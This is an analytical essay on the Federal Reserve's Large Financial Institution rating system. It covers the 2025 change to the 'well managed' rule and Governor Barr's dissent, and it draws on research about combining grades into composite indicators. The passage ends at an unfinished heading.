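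The claim about information is open to challenge. Under both CAMELS and RFI, examiners may use the composite to reflect factors outside the components, and they also use it to record how much each component matters at a particular firm. For example, *Response Document* (Aditya, 2017), an independent consultant's comment on the proposal, recommended a composite that would draw on firms' living wills (plans for their own orderly failure) as well as on the component ratings. The Board decided not to rate living wills as a separate component, so this composite would have contained information that the three component ratings lacked.

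The Board's claim is more convincing for the decision that mattered most to firms. The Board holds that a firm is not in satisfactory condition overall unless it is sound in capital, in liquidity, and in governance and controls. Under that principle, the three grades determined whether a firm was satisfactory, and a composite could only have repeated or contradicted the result. In a footnote, the Board treats the three ratings "taken together" as equivalent to a composite for the "well managed" test, so the LFI system still produces an overall verdict without an overall grade.

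Many of the comments were really about "well managed" status. The American Bankers Association (2018) objected that one Deficient rating would affect the status of the entire firm, which might not reflect its overall condition. It asked the Federal Reserve to require examiners to consider how material a deficiency was in the context of the firm's business. The Financial Services Roundtable wanted a composite rating to be the only basis for "well managed" status, so that a few deficiencies in one area would not penalise a company that was well run overall.

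The Roundtable proposed basing this composite on the average of the three component ratings, not defaulting to the lowest. It called its proposal similar to RFI, although the RFI composite is explicitly not an average. In the same letter, it opposed using a formula to calculate component ratings from smaller grades, because a formula could lead every firm to overlook the same risks.

The Roundtable did not explain how to average grades in words. Coding them from 1 for Broadly Meets to 4 for Deficient-2 gives these results for three hypothetical firms:

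| Capital | Liquidity | Governance and controls | Average | "Well managed" under the 2018 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally Meets (2) | Conditionally Meets (2) | Broadly Meets (1) | 1.67 | Yes |
| Broadly Meets (1) | Broadly Meets (1) | Deficient-1 (3) | 1.67 | No |
| Deficient-2 (4) | Broadly Meets (1) | Broadly Meets (1) | 2.00 | No |

The last firm's grades average to Conditionally Meets, even though its capital problems threaten its safety now or have already made it unsafe. An average would therefore have been a poor way to address the bankers' complaint. A composite rating set by an examiner's judgment would have been better, because the examiner could excuse a narrow governance problem at a strong firm without also excusing a shortage of capital.

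The Board answered that a firm rated Deficient is, by definition, one whose safety and soundness is at significant risk, and that such a firm cannot be well managed. This argument is persuasive only if examiners reserve the grade for problems that serious. They can check their capital and liquidity grades against projected figures, but governance and controls leaves more room for disagreement, and a single business line can decide the grade. In a 2025 letter, the Institute of International Bankers (IIB) called the effect of one Deficient-1 disproportionate and said the grade typically comes from governance and controls.

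Commenters also argued that the new system was more rigid than RFI. The Board replied that Conditionally Meets balanced any rigidity by giving firms notice before a downgrade. Notice gives a firm time to fix a weakness, but it doesn't let the examiner weigh that weakness against the firm's strengths, as a composite does. A firm that couldn't fix one problem in time could be downgraded however strong it was elsewhere.

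Not all commenters wanted a more lenient system. Americans for Financial Reform (2018) generally supported the proposal and praised the capital component as forward-looking. Another commenter wanted a Deficient-1 rating to bar a firm automatically from expanding, but the Board did not adopt an automatic bar.

### Management without a rating of its own

Under RFI, the "well managed" test used the composite rating and the risk management rating, which served as the firm's management rating. The LFI system has no equivalent management rating. The Federal Reserve explained that each of the three components evaluates a different area of the firm's management, so none of them could represent management as a whole. Governance and controls comes closest, but planning for capital and liquidity is also part of management.

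Under CAMELS, examiners count management a second time in the composite rating. The Federal Reserve's system has no composite, but weak management can still lower all three grades, including those that sound purely financial. The American Bankers Association wanted a firm's capital position to count as satisfactory whenever it met the required ratios and passed the numerical part of the annual capital review. The Financial Services Roundtable asked the Board to promise that weaknesses in capital planning alone would not cause a firm to lose its "well managed" status. The Board kept capital planning and positions together in one rating and said only that it would consider how material each problem was.

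### Why the Board chose words

The Board gave much less explanation for writing the grades in words than for omitting a composite, and its arguments against a composite do not explain the use of words. It renamed the top two grades to match their definitions and make them more descriptive, but it did not make a general case for words over numbers.

The Federal Reserve's other reasons concern the number of grades, and would apply equally to a scale from 1 to 4. Examiners had rarely given large firms a 1 or a 5 under RFI, so the Federal Reserve thought that four grades would be more usable than five. Two commenters wanted a "Strong" grade at the top. The Federal Reserve refused because the grade would have no supervisory consequences and might suggest that it expects firms to exceed its expectations.

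In 2004 the Federal Reserve proposed a three-point scale in words for the four subcomponents of its risk management (R) rating. Many commenters asked for a five-point numerical scale instead, to allow finer distinctions and match the rest of the system, and the Federal Reserve agreed. When it moved from five levels to four in 2018, one commenter also objected to the loss of nuance and predicted accidental downgrades. A scale in words with five or six levels would have met that objection.

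### Whether the words are clearer

Anyone can still treat grades given in words as numbers, as the averages above do by coding them from 1 to 4. Such averages may not be meaningful, because the labels show the order of the grades but not how far apart they are. For legal purposes, the Board's regulations reduce the four grades to two by treating the top two as satisfactory and the others as not satisfactory.

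The names of the lowest grades are the weakest part of the case for words. "Deficient-1" and "Deficient-2" use the same adjective and differ only by a numeral. A director who had not read the definitions could not tell that the first refers to future danger and the second to present danger, and might not know which was worse. Bankers also needed to know the consequences of a Deficient-1, which were not clear from its name. The Financial Services Roundtable could not tell when the new grade would put a firm in "troubled condition", a formal status for firms in serious difficulty, so it wanted the Federal Reserve to declare the grade equivalent to a 3 under RFI. The Board responded that a Deficient-1 creates no presumption of troubled condition, though a firm is more likely to be in it if the cause of the grade is capital or liquidity.

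Ordinary words can also carry meanings that a supervisor may not intend. The proposal described good risk management as "strong" as well as effective. The American Bankers Association asked what it would mean for a firm to be more than effective, and the Board deleted "strong" from the description. Using words also does not make a judgment less subjective. Fein (2017), an individual commenter, called the proposed ratings "quite subjective" and wanted clear quantitative requirements.

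The grade Conditionally Meets Expectations is the best argument for using words, because a reader can see from the name that there is a condition, which a bare 2 would not show. But most of the grade's value comes from its definition, which includes an agreed timeframe and a stated consequence for failure. Firms would have had the same warning and the same reason to act if the Federal Reserve had called the grade "2" and kept that definition. The CAMELS definition of a composite 2 already refers to managers who are able and willing to correct weaknesses, but it includes no timeframe or consequence for failing to do so. The FFIEC could add both without giving up its numbers.

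## How separate grades still become one decision

Under US law, whether a holding company may buy certain financial businesses without first asking the Federal Reserve depends on supervisory ratings. The Federal Reserve therefore needs a rule for turning three LFI grades into a yes or a no. It wrote one in 2018 and replaced it in 2025, over the dissent of one of its governors.

### What the law requires

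The Bank Holding Company Act defines "well managed" in section 1841(o)(9) of Title 12 of the US Code. A company or bank must have both of the following:

- a CAMEL composite rating of 1 or 2, or an equivalent rating under an equivalent system (the Act still uses the acronym from before the sixth component);
- at least a satisfactory rating for management, "if such a rating is given".

Even when a bank has a composite, that grade alone doesn't decide the result. Under the law, a bank with a composite of 2 still fails the test if its Management grade is 3.

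In *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework Proposal* (2025), Governor Michael Barr, who dissented that year, explains how this definition came to cover holding companies. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 let a bank holding company become a "financial holding company" if its banks were well managed. Financial holding companies can enter a wider range of businesses, such as underwriting and dealing in securities. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required the holding company itself to be well managed too, but did not change the definition.

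*Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System* (2025), a joint letter from the Bank Policy Institute and American Bankers Association, which represent banks, lists the consequences of losing the status: limits on new financial activities, slower handling of some applications, and the loss of a general permission to invest abroad. The groups add that a company applying through the slower procedure effectively discloses that it isn't well managed, even though the ratings are confidential.

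The LFI system produces neither a composite rating nor a management rating. The Federal Reserve treats the three grades together as equivalent to a composite and none of them as a management rating, so it never applies the management condition to a large holding company. It still had to specify which combinations of the three grades are equivalent to a composite of 1 or 2.

### The old rule and the new one

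Under the rule in force from February 2019, a firm was well managed only if all three of its grades were Broadly Meets or Conditionally Meets Expectations. A single Deficient-1 or Deficient-2 was enough to fail the firm, so the lowest grade determined the outcome. Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, called this worst-component rule the "ascetic principle" in 2020 and suggested that the Board monitor and possibly adjust it.

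The Board adopted a new rule on 5 November 2025, by six votes to one according to Sullivan & Cromwell. The Federal Register (2025) gives its effective date as 16 January 2026. A firm is now well managed if:

- at least two of its grades are Broadly Meets or Conditionally Meets;
- no more than one is Deficient-1;
- none is Deficient-2.

Three components with four possible grades each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles. The old rule required one of the two satisfactory grades on every component, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 profiles passed. The new rule also allows one Deficient-1 if the other two components are satisfactory. Any of the three components can have the Deficient-1, and each of the other two can have either satisfactory grade, which adds 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 profiles for a total of 20.

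| Profile | Number of profiles | Rule from 2019 | Rule since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Deficient grade | 8 | Well managed | Well managed |
| One Deficient-1, no Deficient-2 | 12 | Not well managed | Well managed |
| Two or three Deficient-1 grades, no Deficient-2 | 7 | Not well managed | Not well managed |
| At least one Deficient-2 | 37 | Not well managed | Not well managed |

These counts describe the rule and not the industry, since examiners use some of the 64 profiles far more often than others.

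The new rule isn't equivalent to averaging the grades. If they are coded from 1 to 4 as before, a firm with a Deficient-1 and two Conditionally Meets passes with an average of 2.33, while a firm with a Deficient-2 and two Broadly Meets fails with a better average of 2.00. The Board still fails a firm for any Deficient-2, which marks present danger, but now tolerates one Deficient-1, which marks future danger.

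At the same time, the Federal Reserve dropped the presumption that a Deficient-1 grade would lead to formal or informal enforcement action. It now decides case by case, even for a firm with several Deficient-1 grades. The presumption remains for a Deficient-2.

### How many firms the change affects

Federal Reserve staff estimated the effect twice, first with ratings from the end of 2024 (Burns, Aiken and colleagues, 2025, *Proposal to Revise the Large Financial Institution Rating System*) and then with ratings from the third quarter of 2025 (Chaffee, Hewko and colleagues, 2025, *Final Notice Adopting Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System*).

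| | End of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding companies with LFI ratings | 36 | 36 |
| Not well managed under the old rule | 23 | 17 |
| Would become well managed under the new rule | 8 | 7 |
| Of these, would also meet the full legal test | 3 | 3 |
| Still not well managed under the new rule | 15 | 10 |

The gap between eight firms and three exists because the law also requires every subsidiary bank to be well managed. In the other five groups, a bank's own rating (or, for a foreign group, the rating of its US operations) was unsatisfactory. When a firm must meet several conditions, relaxing one helps only the firms that already meet all the others.

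Of the 23 firms failing at the end of 2024, only an estimated eight would pass under a rule that forgives one Deficient-1. The other 15 must have had at least two Deficient-1 grades or a Deficient-2. The Bank Policy Institute and American Bankers Association wrote that a bank's rating often reflects merely an isolated deficiency in one component, which could fit about a third of the failing firms. That may be an underestimate, since examiners could record one fault under two components and had little reason to avoid doing so under the old rule.

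Six firms left the "not well managed" group between the two estimates, while the old rule was still in force. The Federal Reserve's *Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System*, the final notice of the change, shows the group growing until early 2024 and then shrinking. The totals don't show whether firms fixed their problems or examiners became more lenient.

### Bowman's case against a single deciding grade

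Vice Chair for Supervision Michelle Bowman led the revision. In *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework Proposal*, Bowman (2025) said that nearly two-thirds of large financial holding companies lacked well-managed status, even though their capital and liquidity were substantially above the required levels. She blamed a rule that let one deficiency decide the status without a complete look at the firm's financial and managerial health. When the Board adopted the change, she said in the Federal Reserve's (2025) press release that ratings should reflect overall safety and soundness, "not just isolated deficiencies in a single component".

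The new rule treats the three components alike, so a firm whose only Deficient-1 is for capital also keeps its status. Bowman described the rule as generally requiring a deficiency in capital or liquidity in addition to one in governance and controls before a firm loses that status, and this is probably the most common case.

According to the Board's final notice, in the second quarter of 2025 firms that were not well managed had an average common equity tier 1 ratio (the highest-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, as a share of risk-weighted assets) about 3 percentage points higher than well managed firms. The Board took this as a sign that the old rule did not match firms' actual condition.

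One commenter objected that Congress requires a firm to be both "well capitalized" and "well managed", so ample capital can't prove good management. The Board agreed that the requirements are distinct but held that financial strength is relevant to both. The two bankers' groups went further and argued that an accurate system would produce correlated grades, because strong capital and liquidity are evidence of good management.

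The main disagreement behind the revision is whether governance grades should move with capital. If they should, a well-capitalized firm with poor governance grades looks like an error by the examiners. But a governance grade that always moved with capital would add no information. The Board's comparison is equally consistent with a bad rule and with a governance grade that reflects problems the capital figures don't show.

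The Board also estimated how losing well-managed status affects a firm's growth. Assets at firms that lost it grew by about 3.5 per cent in the year before the loss and about 1.1 per cent in the year after, compared with 6.7 per cent a year at firms that kept it. The firms that lost the status were already growing more slowly, and the Board conceded that the problems behind the downgrade, or the effort of fixing them, could explain part of the drop.

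### Barr's dissent

In *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework*, Barr (2025) describes a firm graded Conditionally Meets for capital and Deficient-1 for governance and controls. Under the new rule, the firm would count as well managed even if it had governance problems in cybersecurity, internal audit, anti-money-laundering controls and consumer compliance all at once.

The example weakens Bowman's argument in one important respect, because a single Deficient grade can reflect several deficiencies. Governor Adriana Kugler shared Bowman's dislike of the old rule but made this point in *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework Proposal* (Kugler, 2025). She noted that examiners might find several deficiencies within one component and the firm could still count as well managed, which she thought would be no more holistic than the old rule.

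The Board replied that experience since 2018 shows that a firm with one Deficient-1 and two satisfactory grades would generally stay safe through a range of conditions, "due to its overall robustness". Commenters questioned how much that period can show, because it included only the COVID-19 recession, when government support was unusually large. The Board answered that it could analyse the LFI system only over the period since its introduction.

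The word "robustness" also fits the rule poorly. A firm with a Deficient-1 and two Conditionally Meets has material weaknesses in all three areas, with no strong area to offset the worst. If the Board wanted strength elsewhere to offset one deficiency, it could have required Broadly Meets in the other two components. Only three of the 12 new profiles would then have passed, bringing the total number of passing profiles to 11.

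Several commenters noted that the holding company of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, would have counted as well managed under the new rule. The Board replied that the failure involved wider problems in risk management and supervision, and left most of them for later reforms.

### What happens to the incentive to repair

Barr also argued that the change would reduce the urgency of fixing serious problems. The Board partly agreed, saying firms might be "marginally less incentivized" to deal with a single Deficient-1. It considered this effect small because a firm that neglects the problem risks a Deficient-2, which still removes the status. Examiners can also order specific fixes or take enforcement action.

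Comparing the two rules suggests that the change has shifted firms' incentives as well as weakened them. Under the old rule, a firm with one Deficient-1 regained its status by fixing that component. Now fixing it doesn't affect the firm's status, and a second Deficient-1 is the greater risk. Managers therefore have a stronger reason to work on a component rated Conditionally Meets, which can drop to Deficient-1 if they miss the agreed timeframe. They could reasonably fix that component before the one already rated Deficient-1.

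Some expansions still need the Federal Reserve's approval, and the Board said it would consider the concerns behind a Deficient-1 where they are relevant to an application. This safeguard is partial, because a well managed firm can start some activities without applying.

In a speech published on 18 November (Federal Reserve, 2025), Barr called the change "tantamount to grade inflation", although the Board lowered the pass mark and left the criteria for the grades unchanged.

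### Whether governance and controls is a management rating

Barr thinks part of the new rule is unlawful. The Act requires at least a satisfactory management rating if supervisors give one, and he considers the governance and controls rating to be a management rating. Both that rating and the Management component of CAMELS cover the quality of management, board oversight, risk management, internal control and audit, and compliance.

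Until 2026 this question made no difference to a firm's status, because a firm with a Deficient-1 in governance and controls lost that status whatever the grade's legal character. Now the question decides whether a firm passes if it has a Deficient-1 in governance and controls and satisfactory grades in the other two components. Four profiles fit that description, and on Barr's reading of the law they should fail, so 16 profiles should pass instead of 20. Though few, these profiles may well include most of the firms that benefit from the change, because the bankers' own letter attributes Deficient ratings largely to governance and controls.

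The Board repeated its 2018 position that all three components evaluate management. The capital component, for instance, covers governance, risk controls and contingency plans, while the CAMELS capital component considers management to a more limited extent. A Deficient-1 in governance and controls therefore reflects less of a firm's management than a 3 for Management does under CAMELS.

Barr had anticipated this defence. In his view, the fact that all three components touch on management can justify a test stricter than the law requires, as in 2018, but not a weaker one.

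The bankers' letter supports the Board but also contains evidence against it. The bankers argue that regulators could abolish the Management component of CAMELS, and they show that each of the other five components already considers managers' abilities or systems. Yet Management still counts as a management rating under the Act. If that overlap doesn't disqualify Management, it is hard to see why a similar overlap should disqualify governance and controls, so the Board can point only to a difference in degree.

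The same dispute affects the Board's claim that the new rule brings the LFI system into line with CAMELS. Under CAMELS, a bank can have a 3 in one component and a composite of 2, but it isn't well managed if that component is Management. So the two systems match only if governance and controls is not a management rating. One commenter also doubted that a Deficient-1 can be equivalent to a composite of 2, since a firm with a Deficient-1 can't fix its problems in the normal course of business, while the weaknesses of a bank rated 2 are well within its managers' ability to correct. The Board answered that a Deficient-1 can indicate a discrete deficiency.

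### One fault recorded twice

Double counting matters more under the new rule. The Bank Policy Institute and American Bankers Association gave the example of a board of directors that receives poor information about capital planning. An examiner could record the fault under capital, because it concerns the oversight of capital planning, and again under governance and controls, because directors are responsible for the information they get.

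Under the old rule, recording the same fault under a second component hardly mattered, because one Deficient-1 was enough to fail the firm. Now a firm passes with one Deficient-1 but fails with two, so the outcome can depend on whether an examiner records a fault once or twice. Two firms with the same weakness could therefore have different legal powers. The bankers' groups asked the Board to count each finding in only one component, but the Board left the grading criteria unchanged.

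Their proposal would close that gap, but when a serious failure of oversight damages both capital planning and governance, examiners would have to leave one of those effects out of the grades. A rule that counts Deficient grades is simple to apply, but its results are only as consistent as examiners' decisions about what to count.

### The composite that nobody asked for

In July 2025 the Board asked, in question 5 of its proposal, whether it should instead add a composite to the LFI system. In *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework Proposal*, Governor Lisa Cook (2025) was concerned that most large firms were not well managed, and thought this might be either because firms were slow to fix problems or because of the system's design. She considered a composite "a potentially better, more comprehensive approach" because it would allow more nuance. Among the other governors,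 Kugler favoured developing one and Bowman mentioned it as a possible later step. The Federal Reserve (2025) said in its press release that the Board would evaluate the option.

None of the ten comments on the proposal supported a composite and several opposed it, so the Board did not add one. It said the new rule already reflected a firm's strength across all three components. Barr objected that the Board had moved from one deficient component to two without seriously considering the more moderate alternative. His complaint is fair, because a lack of support among ten commenters is weak evidence against an idea that three governors had found worth pursuing.

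The bankers' position had changed since 2017, when the Financial Services Roundtable wanted a composite to be the only basis for well managed status. Their experience with CAMELS probably explains the change. The Bank Policy Institute and American Bankers Association took no position on an LFI composite, but they complained that a 3 for Management "almost invariably" leads to a CAMELS composite of 3. If examiners set an LFI composite in the same way, a firm with poor governance might well not count as well managed. Under the new rule, it is guaranteed to count as well managed if its other grades are satisfactory.

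A composite would still have needed a decision rule, because the law would still treat a 2 differently from a 3. But it would have let examiners distinguish a firm graded Deficient-1 for a dozen serious control failures from one given the same grade for a single narrow problem. Both firms failed under the 2019 rule and pass under the current one. With separate grades, though, each firm can work out its status from its three grades without guessing how an examiner will weigh them.

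### The ratings in 2026

The new rule has applied since 16 January 2026, but the ratings of subsidiary banks still limit its effect. The bankers' groups foresaw this and urged the agencies to revise CAMELS as an immediate next step, preferably by abolishing the Management component or replacing it with one for material operational risk.

The FFIEC's proposal of May 2026, which is still pending, would partly address this. It would make a 3 for Management rarer, so some holding companies that now pass the LFI test but fail the full legal test could pass both. The staff estimated that four firms passed the first test but failed the second in the third quarter of 2025.

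## When grades can be combined into one

US bank agencies combine supervisory grades by formula, by judgment or not at all. Economists and statisticians disagree in a similar way about composite indicators, which combine many measures of a country's economy, health or environment into one score. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is a widely used guide from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It describes one group that values a single summary score and another that would keep a good set of indicators separate, mainly because it considers the weights used to combine them arbitrary.

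### Grades that show only an order

An ordinal scale ranks cases but doesn't measure how far apart they are. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, every step is the same size. CAMELS grades are ordinal, because a 3 is worse than a 2 but the FFIEC doesn't say whether the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. Any other numbers in the same order would carry the same information.

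An average assumes that the steps are equal. Take two hypothetical institutions, each with three components on a scale where 1 is best:

| Institution | Grades | Average | Average if a 3 is recoded as a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 3 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A has the better average at first, but recoding the third grade as a 6 gives B the better average. The recoding keeps the grades in the same order and changes nothing about either institution.

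The result depends on the size of the steps. If *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ are the true severities behind the three grades, A has the better average only when 2*g*₁ + *g*₃ < 3*g*₂. Rearranged, this is:

*g*₃ − *g*₂ < 2 × (*g*₂ − *g*₁)

So A ranks ahead if the step from 2 to 3 is less than twice the step from 1 to 2. A banker might think it is. An examiner might point out that a 2 is satisfactory and a 3 is not, and put the second step at three or four times the first. The grades alone don't show which of them is right.

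For this reason, the JRC's *Step 6* (2019), a set of training slides, lists interval-level data among the requirements for a meaningful average. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, criticise the practice of assigning arbitrary numbers to scores that originally showed only an order. Some comparisons hold whatever numbers are used, provided the numbers keep the grades in order. An institution with a better grade in every component stays ahead, and the worst grade in a profile stays the worst.

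A supervisor can also measure the distances between grades by linking each grade to an outcome. In an invented example, records show that 0.2 per cent of banks with a 1 in a given component failed within three years, against 0.5 per cent of those with a 2 and 3 per cent of those with a 3. Replacing the grades with these failure rates gives A an average of 1.13 per cent and B an average of 0.5 per cent, so B looks safer. The distances between grades now reflect differences in failure rates, but averaging the rates still assumes that each component adds to the risk separately.

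### Three rules for the same two profiles

The weighted mean multiplies each grade by a weight and adds the results. With grades *g*ᵢ and weights *w*ᵢ that sum to 1:

weighted mean = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ

It is fully compensatory, like the FDIC's weighted average. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, each raised to the power of its weight:

geometric mean = *s*₁^*w*₁ × *s*₂^*w*₂ × … × *s*ₙ^*w*ₙ

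Multiplying the scores limits how much high scores can make up for a low one, because a very low score pulls down the whole product. This works only if higher scores are better, so CAMELS-style grades, where 1 is best, have to be reversed first. Subtracting each grade from 6 turns A into (5, 5, 3) and B into (4, 4, 4). The worst-component rule allows no such compensation, because it uses the worst grade as the overall grade.

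| Rule, with equal weights | A | B | Better institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean of the grades (lower is better) | 1.67 | 2.00 | A |
| Geometric mean of the reversed scores (higher is better) | 4.22 | 4.00 | A |
| Worst component (lower is better) | 3 | 2 | B |

If A's third grade worsens from 3 to 4, the weighted means tie at 2.00, but A's geometric mean drops to 3.68, below B's 4.00. In a starker example from the OECD handbook, two countries score (21, 1, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 6, 6) on four indicators. Their totals are equal, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

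The choice of rule also affects which improvements raise the overall score most. If the first country raises one of its three weak scores by one point, its geometric mean rises by 19 per cent, while a one-point improvement in the second country raises its mean by 4 per cent. Under an equally weighted sum, the gain is a quarter of a point in both countries, whichever score improves. A geometric mean therefore gives managers more reason to work on the weakest area. The worst-component rule goes further by counting only the worst grade, so (1, 1, 3) and (3, 3, 3) get the same result.

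The handbook applies three rules with equal weights to a technology index for 23 countries. South Korea ranks fifth by the weighted mean, sixteenth by the geometric mean and ninth by a third method that compares countries in pairs.

The geometric mean is a less sensible compromise for bank ratings than it may seem, because unlike an average, it needs data with a true zero, such as weight or income. Subtracting grades from 6 puts the zero one step below the worst grade only for convenience. Subtracting them from 5 would put the zero at the worst grade, so a single 5 would reduce the entire score to zero.

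The worst-component rule works however the grades are spaced, but only if a 3 means the same degree of trouble in every component. That is plausible for CAMELS and for the LFI grades because both systems define their grades partly by supervisory concern or by danger to the firm.

Munda and Nardo recommend pairwise comparison for users who want to avoid compensation. For each pair of countries, the user adds up the weights of the indicators on which each is better, and the country with the larger total wins. This requires only a ranking on each indicator. But a bank that beat another on two of three equally weighted components would win even if its third grade were a 5, which a supervisor could hardly accept. Munda and Nardo acknowledge that such rules can lose information about how large a difference is. Pairwise comparison also ranks institutions against each other, whereas a supervisor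 needs to know whether a particular bank is sound. A supervisor worried about one very bad component is better served by a worst-component rule, or by a softer version such as the limits in the CAMELS definitions.

### What a weight really says

People who set weights usually intend them to express importance. Munda and Nardo prove that in a weighted sum they express something else. Suppose a bank's grade on component *j* gets worse by one step. To leave the total unchanged, its grade on component *r* must improve by:

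*w*ⱼ / *w*ᵣ

The weights therefore determine how much improvement in one component makes up for a decline in another. The FDIC gives capital a weight of 25 per cent and earnings 10 per cent, so in its weighted average an improvement of two and a half grades in earnings exactly offsets a one-grade decline in capital. Someone may believe that capital is two and a half times as important as earnings and still reject that trade-off.

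An exchange rate also depends on the units. Munda and Nardo imagine a sustainability index in which €100 million of national income makes up for losing one percentage point of protected species. If a statistician switches from total income to income per person, the weight has to change, even though nobody values wildlife any differently.

The consistent way to set weights is to ask experts how large a gain in one component would offset a loss in another. This means finding two institutions that differ in only two components and that experts consider equally sound. Each such pair gives one equation, so setting six weights takes five pairs, plus the requirement that the weights add up to 1. Munda and Nardo concede that this is much harder than asking experts what matters most, and that it doesn't work if the scores are uncertain. Examiners might also struggle to find pairs that match exactly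 when grades are whole numbers.

Skipping the exercise can produce trade-offs that nobody intended. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011) calls an index a "mashup" when its makers have neither theory nor established practice to guide their choice of variables and weights. One of his examples is the Human Development Index, in which the United Nations combines life expectancy, schooling and income. He calculated that a country could lose one year of life expectancy and keep the same score if income per person rose by about 50 cents in Zimbabwe, or by almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's income was so low that it would have needed a life expectancy of over 150 years to catch up with the next country in the ranking.

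The United Nations switched to a multiplicative formula in 2010, mainly to stop strengths from substituting perfectly for weaknesses. The value this formula placed on life was apparently unintended. Even when a formula limits how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses, its trade-offs still need to be checked.

### Why stated weight and influence differ

Even when everyone accepts a component's weight, its effect on the results also depends on how much it varies and whether it is correlated with the others. If every bank has a 2 for liquidity, liquidity can't explain why one bank scores better than another, whatever weight it has.

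Correlation between components can matter just as much. Suppose a composite weights three components equally, and all three have the same spread. Two of them always move together, and the third is unrelated to both. The composite is then (2*X* + *Z*)/3, where *X* is the shared value of the first two and *Z* is the value of the third. Its variance is proportional to 2² + 1² = 5, of which *X* contributes 4. *X* therefore accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in the composite, and *Z* for only 20 per cent, although *Z* has a third of the weight.

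Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, applied this kind of measure, the share of a composite's variation that one component accounts for, to six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. In many cases a component's actual influence was very different from its declared importance. Adjusting the weights often couldn't fix this because, given the correlations in the data, no set of positive weights would produce the intended influence.

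Management could dominate CAMELS composites, as some complain it does, even without special consideration, if its grades vary more than those of the other components or move with most of them. One component could also dominate in the LFI system, even though the decision rule treats all three alike. If most Deficient grades are for governance and controls, as the bankers report, that component will largely determine which firms count as well managed.

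Statisticians often respond to correlation between components by dropping one or reducing its weight. The OECD handbook warns against doing this mechanically. In an index of online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003 (1 would mean they moved in perfect step). Only someone who knows the subject can tell whether these measure the same thing, in which case counting both is double counting, or distinct stages of adopting a technology.

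When grades are highly correlated, the choice of weights hardly changes the overall scores. Ravallion shows the limits of this effect using a system close to supervisory ratings. World Bank staff grade the policies of poor countries on 16 criteria in four groups, justify the grades in writing and submit them to review. One composite weights the four groups equally. Another, which the bank uses to allocate cheap loans, gives governance about two-thirds of the weight. The two composites had a correlation of 0.96 in 2009.

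Yet Ravallion estimates that the heavier weight on governance raised the allocations of 16 of the 77 countries by at least 20 per cent and cut those of 15 others by at least as much. The allocation formula magnifies small differences, since a 1 per cent rise in the score brings roughly 5 per cent more money per person. A legal cut-off between composite ratings of 2 and 3 does the same for banks. Two methods can agree about almost every bank and still disagree about those near the cut-off, which have the most at stake.

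### Examiners' judgment against a formula

Either a person or a formula can combine grades, and psychologists have compared the two methods since Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which professionals and simple statistical rules had predicted the same outcomes, such as reoffending or success in training. The rules did at least as well as the professionals in nearly all of them.

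Robyn Dawes went further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). An improper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights are not fitted to data. Dawes found that even equal weights usually beat expert judgment, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. In one example, judges predicted graduate students' grades from their application records. The judges' predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.33 on average, while an equally weighted sum of the same information reached 0.60. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which factors matter but poor at combining them consistently.

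Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found smaller but persistent advantages for formulas over human judgment. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did substantially better than human judgment in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6 to 16 per cent. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), predictions of job performance had a correlation of 0.44 with later results when a formula combined the information and 0.28 when experts did.

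Equally weighted sums can predict well on average, as Dawes found, mostly because the factors are correlated. When most people who score high on one factor also score high on the others, almost any positive weights produce a similar ranking. This explains most of the apparent conflict with measurement theory, under which equal weights on arbitrary scales should be meaningless. The sum can still be badly wrong about someone who scores high on some factors and low on others.

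The research suggests that supervisors should have examiners grade the components and use a formula to produce at least a first version of the composite. That would make composites more consistent. The African Development Bank's staff complete the same questionnaire as the World Bank's, which provides some evidence of how far expert ratings vary between institutions. Ravallion reports that the two sets of governance ratings for African countries had a correlation of 0.67 in 2005 and 0.87 in 2009. The second figure is high, but the two staffs don't work independently, and the comparison can't show whether they disagreed about the facts or about how to weigh them.

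Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for judgment. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. The formula has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data. A bank examiner who discovers that the chief executive has been hiding losses is in the same position. Supervisors have more reason than most to care about such facts, because failures are rare and very costly, and a small gain in average accuracy does little to make up for missing a failure.

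People who may overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions. Judgment clearly outperformed formulas in only a small share of studies, which suggests that real exceptions are uncommon. A supervisor could let examiners depart from a calculated composite if they record the fact that justified it, and then check after a few years whether the departures improved the predictions.

Another objection is that banks would know the formula and could game it. Ravallion describes a cabinet minister whose president ordered him to improve the country's place in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. The minister picked the key indicators, changed a few laws and raised the ranking markedly, but readily admitted that the changes were unlikely to do much for development. This is one anecdote about an unnamed country, and a bank would find gaming harder because it would have to convince an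 examiner before any component grade improved. A bank could still focus on whichever grade was easiest to raise. An examiner who sets the composite by judgment can discount such an improvement.

### Four conditions, tested on banks

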